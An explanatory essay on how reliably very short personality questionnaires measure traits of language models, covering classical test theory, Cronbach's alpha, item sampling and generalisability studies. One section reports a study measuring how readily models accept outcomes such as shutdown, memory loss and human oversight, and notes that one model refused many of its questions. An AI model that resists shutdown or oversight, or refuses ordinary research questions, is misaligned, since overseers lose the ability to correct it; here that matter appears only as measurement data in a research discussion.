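# Very Short Questionnaires for Measuring Traits of Language Models: Reliability, Validity and Claims about Linked Traits

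## What is a very short questionnaire, and what does a scale lose with fewer items?

A psychological questionnaire turns answers to written statements into a number that stands for a trait, meaning a lasting tendency such as extraversion, honesty or anxiety. The NEO-PI-R, a standard personality inventory, has 240 statements and takes a person about 45 minutes. Very short questionnaires have only one to five statements per trait. Psychologists wrote them for surveys and other studies in which people have only a minute or so to spare. Researchers now also give them to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They collect scores on several traits from a number of models, or from one model under different instructions, and often report that two of the traits are correlated. The value of such a report depends first on how well a few questions can measure a trait.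 Psychologists worked out most of this by studying people, long before researchers gave questionnaires to language models.

### From prompt to score

Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann (2003) published one of the best-known short questionnaires, the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI), in *A very brief measure of the Big-Five personality domains*. It covers the "Big Five", the broad traits many psychologists use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. Each trait has two statements, called items. Each item is a pair of descriptors after the words "I see myself as", and the respondent rates it from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly).

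To give the extraversion part to a model, a researcher writes a prompt that explains the seven-point scale, requests a single number in reply, and ends with the item "Extraverted, enthusiastic". Suppose the model answers 6. A second prompt has the same instructions and the item "Reserved, quiet", and the model answers 3. Agreement with the first item means more extraversion, so the item is forward-keyed. Agreement with the second means less, so it is reverse-keyed, and the researcher has to flip the answer before using it. On a seven-point scale that means subtracting it from 8, which turns the 3 into a 5. The average of 6 and 5 is 5.5, and that is the model's extraversion score. The two items together make up a scale, and the model is the respondent, the unit that gets one score. (In other studies the respondent is a model playing one character, or a single run.)

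Gosling and colleagues gave the TIPI to 1,813 Texas undergraduates, whose extraversion scores averaged 4.44 with a standard deviation of 1.45. The model's score of 5.5 is about 0.7 standard deviations above that average. If the model had answered 5 instead of 6 to the first item, its score would be 5.0 and the gap would shrink by almost half. Two seven-point items allow only thirteen different scores, and changing one answer by one point moves the score by about a third of a standard deviation.

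The 5.5 might owe a lot to chance, and the model might not get the same score again. This is a question of reliability, the share of the variance in scores that is not random error. Even a perfectly repeatable score might have little to do with extraversion, which is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named trait. The number of items affects reliability and validity in different ways, and its effect on reliability is easier to calculate.

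### True score, error and the number of items

Classical test theory, the framework behind most questionnaire research, splits every score in two:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a respondent would get over endless repetitions of the same measurement. The error is whatever pushes a single result above or below that average. For example, a person might misread a word or be in a passing mood, and a model might pick its next word partly by chance. The name "true" can mislead, because the true score includes any consistent bias. If a model tends to choose high numbers whatever the statement, repeating the measurement won't average that tendency out.

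Across a set of respondents both parts vary, and as long as they are unrelated their variances add up. That gives the definition of reliability:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error)

Reliability depends on who the respondents are. If they hardly differ from one another, there is little true variance, and reliability drops even if the wording stays the same. Lee (2026), in *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*, therefore treats reliability as a property of one administration of a questionnaire, not of the questionnaire itself. In one analysis that Lee cites, the reliability of the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale ranged from .41 to .86 across 34 samples of people.

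Now take a scale of k items, each of which carries the same true score plus an error of its own. In the average of the k answers the true part stays as it was, while the errors partly cancel, so that their variance falls to one k-th of its size for a single item. Let r be the correlation between any two of the items, which under these assumptions is also the reliability of one item alone. If one item has a variance of 1, then r of that is true variance and 1 − r is error. The average of k items therefore has a reliability of r / (r + (1 − r)/k), and multiplying top and bottom by k gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

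reliability = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With r = .25, an ordinary value for items that cover a broad trait, the formula gives these results:

| Items (k) | Reliability | Spread of error, as a multiple of the spread of true scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | 1.73 |
| 2 | .40 | 1.22 |
| 3 | .50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | .57 | 0.87 |
| 5 | .63 | 0.77 |
| 10 | .77 | 0.55 |
| 12 | .80 | 0.50 |

The last column shows that with two items, respondents' scores differ more through random error than through anything stable about the respondents. With three items, the two contribute equally, and it takes twelve to cut the spread of the error to half that of the true scores. Gains in reliability shrink quickly, from .15 for the second item to about .01 for the twelfth.

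The number of items needed for a reliability of .80 depends on r, the average correlation between items. At r = .50, four items are enough, while at r = .10 it takes 36. The .80 threshold is a convention. Lee notes that researchers usually trace such thresholds to the textbook author Jum Nunnally, who recommended .70 for early-stage research and .90 for applied decisions. Many longer questionnaires also fall below .80. Lee recalculated reliability for 889 public datasets, all with at least three items and many with far more, and 30% fell below .80 on a lenient definition and 52% on a strict one. Even so, a reliability of .40 for a two-item scale is low.

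The formula assumes that the items are parallel, meaning that they carry the same true score with the same amount of error, and that their errors are independent. Real items are never quite parallel, and moderate departures make the formula an approximation. Correlated errors are a more serious problem. If a respondent's tendency to choose high numbers raises the answers to two forward-keyed items, the items correlate for a reason unrelated to the trait, and this inflates the formula's estimate of reliability. Repeating one item twelve times also doesn't make a twelve-item scale, because any oddity in its wording is repeated too.

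### Cronbach's alpha and the breadth of a trait

Researchers can't observe true scores, so they estimate reliability from respondents' answers. The usual estimate is Cronbach's alpha, which needs only one administration. When the items have equal variances, alpha is the Spearman-Brown formula with the observed mean correlation between items in place of r. If items measure the same thing, respondents who score high on one will score high on the others, so alpha treats whatever the items do not share as error.

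Alpha cannot be computed for a one-item scale. For two items, it depends on a single correlation, which is estimated imprecisely when there are few respondents. Suppose a researcher tests 30 models and finds a correlation of .25 between the two items, which gives an alpha of .40. The usual 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −.12 to .56, and the corresponding alphas run from −.28 to .72, so the scale could be decent or useless.

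The larger problem is treating whatever the items do not share as error. Gosling and colleagues had room for only two items per trait, and they chose items that differed, to cover both ends of each trait and as much of its content as they could. As they expected, their alphas were low. The table gives each alpha, the correlation it implies between the two items (calculated from the formula), the correlation between scores six weeks apart for 180 of the students, and the correlation with the same trait on the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI).

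| TIPI scale | Alpha | Implied correlation between the two items | Correlation over six weeks | Correlation with the BFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .68 | .52 | .77 | .87 |
| Agreeableness | .40 | .25 | .71 | .70 |
| Conscientiousness | .50 | .33 | .76 | .75 |
| Emotional stability | .73 | .57 | .70 | .81 |
| Openness | .45 | .29 | .62 | .65 |

The agreeableness scale has an alpha of .40, which implies that 60% of the variance in its scores is error. But the scores correlate .71 with scores from six weeks later, so some of that 60% must be stable. The two items are "Sympathetic, warm" and "Critical, quarrelsome", and some people are consistently both warm and quarrelsome. Differences in warmth that are unrelated to quarrelsomeness are stable and belong to the trait as most people understand it, but they count as error in the calculation of alpha. If both items have the same variance,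 the figures imply that about 25% of an item's variance is shared with the other item, about 39% is stable but specific to the item, and only about 36% is noise. People can remember their earlier answers, which may raise the correlation over time a little, but hardly enough to explain the difference between .40 and .71.

The correlations with the BFI support the same conclusion, but three of them are higher than the scales' alphas would seem to allow. If the errors of two measures are unrelated, a scale cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its own reliability. For agreeableness, with an alpha of .40, that limit is .63, but the correlation was .70. Extraversion and conscientiousness also exceeded their limits. Either alpha understates the reliability of these scales, or the two questionnaires share some of their errors. Both are probably true, since the students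 completed the TIPI and the BFI in the same battery, and Gosling and colleagues had taken some of the TIPI's descriptors from the BFI. None of the five scales exceeded its limit when correlated with the NEO-PI-R, which a subgroup completed six weeks later.

Gosling and colleagues call their scales an example of how validity can exceed reliability "as indexed by alpha", and they advise anyone who needs a reliability figure for the TIPI to use the test-retest correlation instead. Lee describes alpha as a lower bound on the reliability of a summed score. For two or three items chosen for their variety, alpha can be far below the true reliability. It is a lower bound only if the items' errors are independent, and shared response habits can push it above the true reliability.

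A two-item scale can easily reach a high alpha. A researcher who wants to measure extraversion can write "I am talkative" and "I talk a lot". Respondents will answer the two almost identically, and if the correlation is .80, alpha is .89. But the scale now measures talkativeness and leaves out sociability, assertiveness and energy. Psychometricians call such a scale a bloated specific. *Developing and Improving Personality Inventories Using Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Barends and de Vries, 2024) uses this term to describe the problem and notes that long questionnaires have it to some extent too, since most contain items that repeat similar content in slightly different words.

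A short scale can have a higher alpha than another of the same length and still measure a broad trait less well. In an invented example, a trait consists of four equally important facets, any two of which correlate .40, and each item reflects one facet with a reliability of .60. Two items on the same facet correlate .60 and have an alpha of .75, but their scale correlates only .64 with the whole trait. Two items on different facets correlate .24 and have an alpha of .39, but their scale correlates .73 with the trait, so choosing between the two scales by alpha would select the worse one. Four items, one for each facet, have an alpha of .56, and their scale correlates .88 with the trait.

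A low alpha is still not a good sign. Two items may fail to correlate because they cover different parts of a trait, because there is no trait to cover, or because the respondents answered at random. Alpha is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as correlations over time and with longer questionnaires. For the TIPI, this evidence shows that the first explanation is right.

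### What short forms keep and lose in people

The TIPI scales correlated .77 on average with their BFI counterparts. For comparison, Gosling and colleagues quote correlations between the BFI and two much longer inventories, .81 for a set of 100 adjectives and .73 for a 60-item form of the NEO. By this measure, the ten-item TIPI did as well as the 60-item NEO. When the TIPI and the BFI were compared with the NEO-PI-R six weeks later, the TIPI had lower correlations for extraversion (.65 against .76) and openness (.56 against .68), but the two were level for emotional stability at .66.

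The losses are clearer when the other variable is outside the Big Five. People who score high on openness tend to like what Gosling and colleagues classify as reflective and complex music. This correlation was .42 when openness was measured with the BFI, .28 with the two TIPI items, and .16 with a single item. Other correlations shrank less, such as the one between extraversion and a scale of how readily people speak up, which was .58 with the BFI and .53 with the TIPI. The overall pattern of which variables correlated with which trait was also nearly the same for short and long forms. But a researcher who used only the single item would have reported a weak link between openness and musical taste, which the BFI shows to be fairly strong.

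That single item came from a companion instrument with one item per trait. Each item listed eight descriptors, some of them negated, to cover a whole trait in one rating. Even so, the five items correlated only .65 on average with the BFI. Their average correlation with themselves over two weeks was .68, compared with .80 for the BFI. Gosling and colleagues had tried plain labels in a pilot study, and "Conscientious" worked poorly. Students' ratings of themselves on that word correlated only .22 with their scores on the BFI's conscientiousness scale. The correlation was .36 when lay people used the word to rate someone else, and .81 when the raters knew the Big Five. The students evidently did not take the word in its technical sense. Such a misunderstanding does more harm in a one-item scale than in a ten-item scale, because no other items contribute to the score.

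Barends and de Vries gave 682 people two questionnaires on the HEXACO model, which adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility, to a set much like the Big Five. The ten-item scales of the HEXACO-60 had alphas from .74 to .81, and the four-item scales of the Brief HEXACO Inventory had alphas from .45 to .61. Having fewer items accounts for most of that drop. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the long scales have mean correlations between items of about .22 to .30, and four items with those correlations should give alphas of .53 to .63. The rest of the drop is consistent with the brief form having somewhat more varied items.

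The two forms share no items, but in a subsample of 228 people the brief scales, with a mean alpha of .53, correlated .72 on average with the long ones. The brief scales also correlated with other measures as expected from earlier research. For example, the brief honesty-humility scale correlated −.35 with social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups, although its alpha in this subsample was only .38.

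That study mainly tested whether ChatGPT could write such a questionnaire. ChatGPT more or less succeeded, with 24 items that had a mean alpha of .51 and correlated .68 with the long form. Barends and de Vries then told it to rewrite the items for higher internal consistency, which brought no detectable gain. In a separate version, they asked for better coverage of content, which significantly lowered the alphas of two of the six scales. The obvious way to raise alpha at a fixed length is to make the items more alike, but ChatGPT kept a different facet in every item even when the instructions didn't require it.

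The brief and long HEXACO forms share no items, which matters when comparing them. Some other short forms do share items with the long version, such as the BFI-10, another widely used ten-item questionnaire, which takes its items from the BFI. When the same answers enter both the short and the long score, their errors do too, so a high correlation between the two scores is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, if two items are taken from an eight-item scale whose items correlate .25 on average, the two-item score will correlate .74 with the full score, but only .54 with a separate eight-item scale of the same quality.

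So far we have treated the items of a scale as fixed. Generalisability theory, a later extension of the classical approach, treats them as a sample from all the items that someone might have written. It splits the variance in scores among several sources: differences between respondents, items and occasions, and the tendency of particular respondents to react to particular items. *Does the Length of a Questionnaire Matter?* applies both approaches to longer and shorter scales from the NEO-PI-R and BFI families. In the classical analysis, longer scales were generally better. The generalisability analysis showed that the sources of variance also change with the length of the scale, and that whether a longer scale is better depends on the decision being made. An item that is easy to agree with doesn't affect a judgement that one respondent is more extraverted than another, since it is equally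 easy for both. It matters a lot when judging whether a respondent is extraverted in absolute terms, and a scale with only two items is unlikely to balance easy items against hard ones. The paper warns against judging a questionnaire by reliability and length alone. Lee points out that a coefficient that allows for the sampling of items can never exceed one that takes the items as fixed, so the usual reliability figures are, if anything, too favourable for anyone interested in the trait and not in those particular items.

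Short scales cause another problem when researchers compare several explanations of the same behaviour. Suppose an analysis includes conscientiousness, measured with one item, and a newly proposed trait, measured with twenty. If the two traits overlap, the noisy one-item measure captures only part of what conscientiousness contributes, and some of the rest is wrongly attributed to the new trait. The analysis then understates the effect of personality and overstates the effect of the new trait. Comparisons of very short and longer measures among employees and college students have found this pattern, most strongly for single items. Researchers can therefore miss real effects and also report effects that don't exist.

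### Judging a short scale by its purpose

People who build short scales know about these losses, but argue that critics judge the scales by the wrong standard. *Can’t We Make It Any Shorter?* makes this argument about large social surveys. Most psychological scales are long because they were designed for decisions about individuals, where an error can leave someone without a job or a diagnosis. A survey needs measures that work for a population as a whole, and it has no room for long ones. The paper adds that the common estimators of reliability are not always appropriate for scales with very few items, which fits the TIPI's record with alpha.

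When a survey reaches 1,000 people, the random errors in their scores largely cancel in the average, so even a scale with a reliability of .40 estimates the group's mean quite precisely. The same scale measures any one person poorly. It is also poorly suited to correlating one trait with another, because a larger sample doesn't remove the random error in each person's score, and that error pulls the correlation towards zero.

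A longer scale is not always better. Gosling and colleagues cite work on depression by Matthias Burisch, in which a nine-item scale agreed with peers' judgements as well as the full fifty-item scale did (.54 against .51). Shorter forms also spare respondents the fatigue and annoyance of answering what looks like the same question over and over. But nine items is still far more than the TIPI uses for each trait. Gosling and colleagues compare their scale to a harm-reduction programme such as a methadone clinic. They would prefer that researchers used longer measures, but some will not, and a short scale with known properties is better than an improvised one. They offer it for studies where time is very short, where personality is not the main topic, or where the researcher can tolerate the loss of precision. A study whose main finding is a correlation between two personality traits fails the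 second condition and will usually have trouble meeting the third.

The first condition also mostly doesn't apply to language models. A model can answer all 240 items of the NEO-PI-R in minutes for very little money, and the argument that long questionnaires bore people has no obvious counterpart for models. Researchers still use short forms on models, presumably partly out of habit, which is no reason to prefer them. The TIPI and similar questionnaires are free, familiar and easy to paste into a prompt, and their length was already fixed in human psychology.

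Comparison with people is a better reason to use the two-item scale. Published norms apply only to the items used to collect them, so a researcher who wants to compare a model's score of 5.5 with the students' 4.44 has to use the same two statements the students answered. The researcher can also add more items, and report the two-item score for the comparison and a longer scale's score for everything else.

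The strongest reason to use a short questionnaire is repeated measurement. A researcher may want to follow a score through a long conversation or across versions of a model saved during training. With 100 saved versions, 20 assigned characters and 5 repetitions of each item, the TIPI takes 100,000 answers and the NEO-PI-R would take 2.4 million. In a conversation, every item and answer also becomes part of the text the model responds to next, so a long questionnaire in the middle could alter what is being studied. Psychologists devised short scales for much the same situation, and here a short form may be the only practical choice. The researcher can still give the long form at a few of the measuring points, in separate copies of the conversation if necessary, and check that the two scores rise and fall together.

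## What does reliability mean when the respondent is a language model?

Each student who fills in the TIPI is one respondent, but a researcher who gives it to language models has to decide what counts as a respondent. The same two extraversion items can go to thirty different models, to one model playing thirty characters, or to one model thirty times. Each choice produces thirty rows of answers, from which the researcher can compute an alpha. Reliability depends on how much the respondents differ, so the three alphas describe different things and can differ widely even though the items are the same.

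### Models, characters and runs

Suppose random error adds a variance of 0.25 to each answer for every respondent. Thirty characters, from a recluse to a game-show host, should differ widely in extraversion, so suppose their true scores have a variance of 1. Averaging two items halves the error variance, which gives a reliability of 1 / (1 + 0.125), or .89. Thirty chatbots in their default manner probably resemble one another much more, because their developers all train them to be pleasant assistants. If their true scores have a variance of 0.05, reliability drops to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.125), or .29. Thirty runs of one model under one prompt measure a single respondent thirty times, so the true scores are identical and the reliability is zero, even if the answers barely vary.

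*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes alphas of this last kind, with each of a model's 30 runs as one observation. The paper treats a negative or near-zero alpha as a sign that the model hardly varies from run to run. It also reports the correlation between trait averages from the odd-numbered and even-numbered runs, which can be high even when alpha is negative or near zero. But a model that varied a lot could also have an alpha near zero. If sampling noise affects each answer independently, an accidentally high answer to one item doesn't go with a high answer to another, so alpha stays around zero whether the noise is small or large. An alpha across runs therefore doesn't show how good a scale is.

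When the respondents are characters, alpha depends on which characters the researcher picks. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had several models answer a short form of the Eysenck personality questionnaire as different populations of characters. GPT-4's alpha for neuroticism was .94 in the ordinary population and .71 in one with neuroticism turned up to the maximum. Its alpha for psychoticism (roughly, coldness and impulsiveness) fell from .61 to .40 when the characters were all high on that trait, as it also did for the other three models. The items and models stayed the same, but characters at the extreme of a trait have less room to differ on it, so there is less true variance for the scale to pick up. The results give no neuroticism alpha for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the highly neurotic population, as would happen if every character had given the same answers.

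Alpha also depends on the kind of description the model is given. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Big Five Inventory and eight related tests, 13 scales in all. In one condition, the models answered as 150 characters, each described in four or five everyday sentences about things like jobs and hobbies. Alpha reached the customary threshold of .70 on all 13 scales for GPT-4 and on 11 for GPT-3.5. In the other condition, the models answered as 1,000 real British survey respondents, described mostly by demographic facts such as age, income and number of children. Only three or four of the 13 scales reached .70, and several alphas were between .10 and .50. The demographic facts may have done little to distinguish the characters, since the answers clustered on the socially desirable side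 of each Big Five trait.

A researcher can also raise alpha by writing prompts that give the characters widely different levels of the trait. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) adapted the MMPI-2, a clinical inventory of 567 true-or-false statements, and found alphas mostly around .8 in persona-prompted models, similar to those for people. The prompts combined everyday descriptions with sentences meant to raise or lower a character on one of 15 traits. If a model follows such sentences at all, the items on that trait will correlate across the characters. The high alphas are therefore evidence that the model can play a part consistently, but they don't establish whether models differ reliably when they aren't playing one.

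The respondents in a reliability estimate therefore have to be the same kind as the respondents in the claim. "Models that describe themselves as more honest also describe themselves as less anxious" is a claim about differences between models, so an alpha calculated across one model's characters does not support it. That alpha is needed for claims about how the model's characters differ from each other. For a claim about one model's level, such as that it scores higher on extraversion than the average student, the researcher needs to know the error around the score in scale points, and repeated runs measure part of that error. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) separates such cases by calculating alpha for the same scales twice, once across persona prompts and once across changes in the model's settings.

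### What makes an answer change

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adapts psychologists' usual reliability checks to language models. Test-retest reliability becomes agreement between independent runs of the same prompt, which is sensitive to random word sampling, tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic, and unannounced updates by the provider. Parallel-forms reliability becomes agreement between prompts that are worded differently but mean the same thing. The paper also includes a warning about caching. If a provider stores a reply and resends it, ten identical answers may all come from a single run.

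These checks cover only some of the ways in which two measurements of one model can differ:

| Source of error | What differs between two measurements | What averages it out |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model's random choice of words | More runs of the same prompt |
| Paraphrase | The wording of the item or the instructions | More wordings |
| Option order | Whether the answer scale starts with "agree" or "disagree" | Both orders |
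| Item order | Which items the model has already answered in the conversation | More orders |
| Conversation history | Other text that comes before the questionnaire | More histories |
| Choice of items | Which statements stand for the trait | More items |
| Choice of instrument | The questionnaire or the type of task | More instruments |

Repeating a prompt varies only the source of error in the first row. The wording, order and items stay the same in every run, so any error they add doesn't average out. Suppose sampling adds an error variance of 0.16 to an answer and wording adds 0.09. A single answer then has an error variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.50. After 100 runs of one wording, little sampling error remains, but the variance is still 0.16/100 + 0.09, and the standard deviation is about 0.30. If the researcher instead writes ten wordings and runs each ten times, the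 variance is 0.16/100 + 0.09/10, and the standard deviation is about 0.10. Both plans take 100 answers, but the first gives a precise estimate only of how the model responds to one wording.

An even easier way to remove most of the sampling error is to set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most probable next word. This does not affect the errors in the other rows of the table. Runs can therefore agree almost perfectly even though the score would change if the researcher swapped two items.

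*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes sampled sources of error from fixed ones. Items, prompt wordings and repetitions are samples from a larger pool, so their errors shrink as a study includes more of them. The temperature, the model and the scoring method are fixed choices, and averaging within a study doesn't reduce their effects. The researcher has to repeat the study under other choices or report how far the result moves. The paper also requires that all paraphrases of an item measure the same thing. If one version is about worrying and another is about panicking, the difference between the answers isn't wording error, because worrying and panicking are different tendencies.

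What counts as error also depends on the claim. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), a single personality assessment of GPT-4o mini had a reliability of .67, and the average of several had a reliability of .91. When situational prompts came before the questionnaire, these fell to .64 and .85, and Gemini's single-assessment reliability fell from .96 to .86. The effect of a situation is error if a researcher wants to measure the model's general tendencies, but it is the object of study if the researcher wants to know whether a distressing conversation changes the model's answers. In the second case, averaging over situations would remove the effect being studied.

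### Early evidence for and against stable scores

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) report the most favourable findings in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, a preprint published in a journal in 2025. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families on two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item BFI. Each respondent was a combination of one of 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes"), one of five introductions to the item and one of five ways of presenting the answer scale, which gave 1,250 respondents per model. Each item had a separate prompt, so no answer could influence another.

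Serapio-García and colleagues measured each scale's reliability with alpha, Guttman's lambda-6 and McDonald's omega. Lambda-6 measures how well each item can be predicted from all the others. Omega estimates how much of the variance comes from a factor common to all the items and, unlike alpha, allows some items to reflect that factor more strongly than others. All three indices averaged in the mid to high .90s for two versions of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model that Google had trained to follow instructions. The base version, without that training, had alphas between −.55 and .67. Among models with instruction training, reliability was generally higher for larger ones.

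Two features of the design limit what these figures imply for short scales. The first is the length of the questionnaires. The IPIP-NEO has 60 items per trait, and with 60 items an alpha of .95 requires a mean correlation between items of only .24. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two such items would have an alpha of .39. The researchers also report broadly similar results for the BFI. With about nine items per trait, an alpha of .95 would require a mean correlation of .68, which would give two items an alpha of .81. The headline figures therefore don't show whether a two-item scale would be poor or quite good on these models.

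The other feature is how the prompts vary. If one layout of the answer scale leads a model to describe itself as more extraverted on every item, the item scores rise and fall together across the 1,250 prompts. Alpha then counts the effect of the layout as true variance, although a researcher who wanted to know how extraverted the model is would call it error.

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, treated such changes as possible error. They combined five instruction templates, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five styles of answer label and two option orders into 2,500 settings, and gave the BFI to four models in each setting, with the temperature at zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across the settings, on a five-point scale. When they compared the average for one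 option, such as one language or template, with the remaining settings, only 7 of 135 comparisons showed a difference above 0.15. The scores also stayed level in fortnightly tests from September 2023 to January 2024. They concluded that reliability was satisfactory, largely because people's scores vary more, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9.

That comparison mixes two kinds of spread. The spread of 0.3 to 0.4 comes from measuring one respondent in many ways, so it is error, whereas the human figures mostly reflect differences between people. Reliability depends on how large the error is relative to the differences between models. If models differed as much as people do, with a standard deviation of 0.7, an error of 0.3 would give a single setting a reliability of .84. If the standard deviation between models were only 0.3, the reliability would be .50. Huang and colleagues acknowledge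 that their changes to the items rule out the use of Cronbach's alpha, so the description "satisfactory" is not based on a reliability coefficient of the usual kind.

Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*. They turned 693 questions from 39 questionnaires into yes-or-no form and tested whether models' answers stayed the same after changes that should not matter. Some models could not answer in this format at all. Falcon-7B always gave a valid answer under the standard prompt, but never did when a single space followed the final colon. When spacing, punctuation or separators changed, GPT-4 kept between 88% and 95% of its answers, depending on the change, while the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 kept between 0% and 89%.

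Most models did fairly well when Shu and colleagues reversed the order of the options or replaced "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false". They did badly when the researchers negated the statement, which should flip the answer. Ten of 15 models scored close to chance or below it on this test. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored at least .6 on all four kinds of change. Assigning a personality in the prompt lowered consistency under negation on average, although it sometimes helped on questions about that personality.

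The two studies examined different kinds of consistency, so these results do not contradict the high alphas. Alpha compares answers to different items across many respondents, while Shu and colleagues compared answers to the same item before and after a change to the prompt. A model could answer all extraversion items in line with an assigned biography and still change its answers when a line break is removed. Most of the models in their study are small and now old, so the percentages describe a past generation, but the distinction between the two kinds of consistency still holds.

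The largest test of this kind is PERSIST, which Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) describe in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. It covers more than two million answers from 25 open-source models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models answered the BFI and a 27-item questionnaire on the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. In the main experiment, each model received the items in 250 random orders, one at a time, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. The temperature was zero, so sampling added almost no variation. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

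Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones, but their scores were also more extreme, and Tosato and colleagues point out that answers near the end of a scale have little room to vary. Keeping earlier answers in the conversation made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters much less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. The correlation between model size and the change in variability was −.51. Using 100 paraphrases of each item increased variability further in the four largest models but had no clear effect in the rest. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer also mostly increased variability. Rewriting the items to suit a language model, for example "Focuses on negative aspects" in place of "Is depressed, blue", made no significant difference.

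Huang and colleagues called a spread of about 0.3 satisfactory, while Tosato and colleagues, in PERSIST, called a spread of about the same size instability. The figures are not quite comparable, because PERSIST measures the spread of answers to single questions and Huang and colleagues measure the spread of averages over eight to ten items. Neither study compares its spread with the differences between models, and without that comparison the number doesn't justify either verdict.

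The question-level figure is more useful for short scales. If item order shifts each answer independently by 0.3, the error is 0.10 in a nine-item average and 0.21 in a two-item average. Suppose the true scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 0.3. If item order were the only source of error, nine items would have a reliability of .90 and two items .67. A researcher can avoid this error by asking each item in a new conversation, as Serapio-García and colleagues did. The score then describes how the model answers isolated questions, and people who use the model in long conversations may never see that behavior.

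### Generalisability theory, step by step

These studies mostly vary one thing at a time, or vary many things and pool the results. Generalisability theory can separate the sources of variation within a single study. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) is a rare complete example with recent models, though it covers preferences rather than personality traits. Hung measured how willing each of eight models was to accept 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, including shutdown, loss of memory between conversations, free time and human oversight.

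He used five instruments:

- a forced choice between two described situations
- a task in which the model collects points until a stated cost, graded in numbers, becomes too high
- the same task with the cost graded in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another
- a question asking the model to predict its own forthcoming choice

Every instrument presented every outcome to every model five times. This is called a fully crossed design, and separating the sources of error depends on it.

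The object of measurement is the thing whose differences count as true variance. Here it is a model's profile, meaning which outcomes it accepts more readily than others. Everything else that varies is a facet, a possible source of error. Because the five instruments use different units, Hung standardised the scores within each combination of model and instrument. This removes differences in overall level between models or instruments and leaves only differences in how the outcomes compare.

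The calculation needs a score in every cell, and three models failed to provide one. Hermes often ran past the length limit or gave malformed answers, Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and answered exactly zero to every scored exchange-rate item, and Llama also left gaps. The balanced analysis therefore rests on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It divides the variance in their scores as follows:

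| Component | Variance | Share of total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.188 | 17.9% | All models and instruments favour some outcomes |
| Instrument × outcome | 0.312 | 29.7% | An instrument favours some outcomes, whatever the model |
| Model × outcome | 0.028 | 2.7% | A model favours some outcomes, whatever the instrument |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 0.196 | 18.6% | A model favours some outcomes on one instrument only |
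| Residual | 0.328 | 31.1% | Answers differ between repetitions |

Only the model-by-outcome component is both specific to a model and stable across instruments. The three-way component is also specific to a model, but it changes with the instrument. For example, one model might rate free time above engaging work in a forced choice and below it in the points task, while another does the reverse. Together the two components have a variance of 0.224. The three-way component makes up 87.6% of this model-specific variance and 18.6% of the total variance.

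Estimates from limited data are noisy, so some dependence on the instrument would appear even if none existed. Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one true profile behind all five instruments. In these simulations, the share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%. In the real data, it stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when he left out any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes poorly suited to one of the points tasks.

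The components also give a generalisability coefficient, a reliability that counts a change of instrument as error. Each error component shrinks according to how many times the study sampled it. With five instruments and five repetitions, the three-way variance is divided by 5 and the residual by 25:

coefficient = 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196/5 + 0.328/25) = .348

(The published figure uses unrounded components.) Changing the numbers in the denominators gives the coefficient for studies that nobody has run:

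| Instruments | Repetitions per instrument | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | .051 |
| 5 | 5 | .348 |
| 5 | 10 | .378 |
| 10 | 5 | .516 |
| 40 | 5 | .810 |

Increasing the repetitions from five to ten raises the coefficient by .030, while increasing the instruments from five to ten raises it by .168 with the same number of additional answers. Reaching a coefficient of .80 would take about 38 instruments with five repetitions each. With only one instrument, more repetitions would shrink the residual toward zero but leave the three-way variance unchanged, so the coefficient would level off at about .12.

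*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for tests in which one language model grades the answers of others. Only adding graders, not test questions, reduces the graders' tendency to favour particular systems. The paper also explains that repetitions are still useful because, with a single run per cell, the highest-order interaction can't be separated from random noise. In Hung's design, a single run per cell would have merged the 18.6% with the 31.1%.

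The same reasoning applies to a two-item personality scale. More runs reduce sampling error and more items reduce the error from the choice of items, but neither changes any effect specific to rating oneself on a numbered scale. We can't tell from Hung's figures how large that effect is for personality scores. He planned to include a rating-scale questionnaire on well-being but could not get a licence in time, so none of his five instruments resembles the TIPI. A forced choice and a points task also differ more from each other than two personality questionnaires do.

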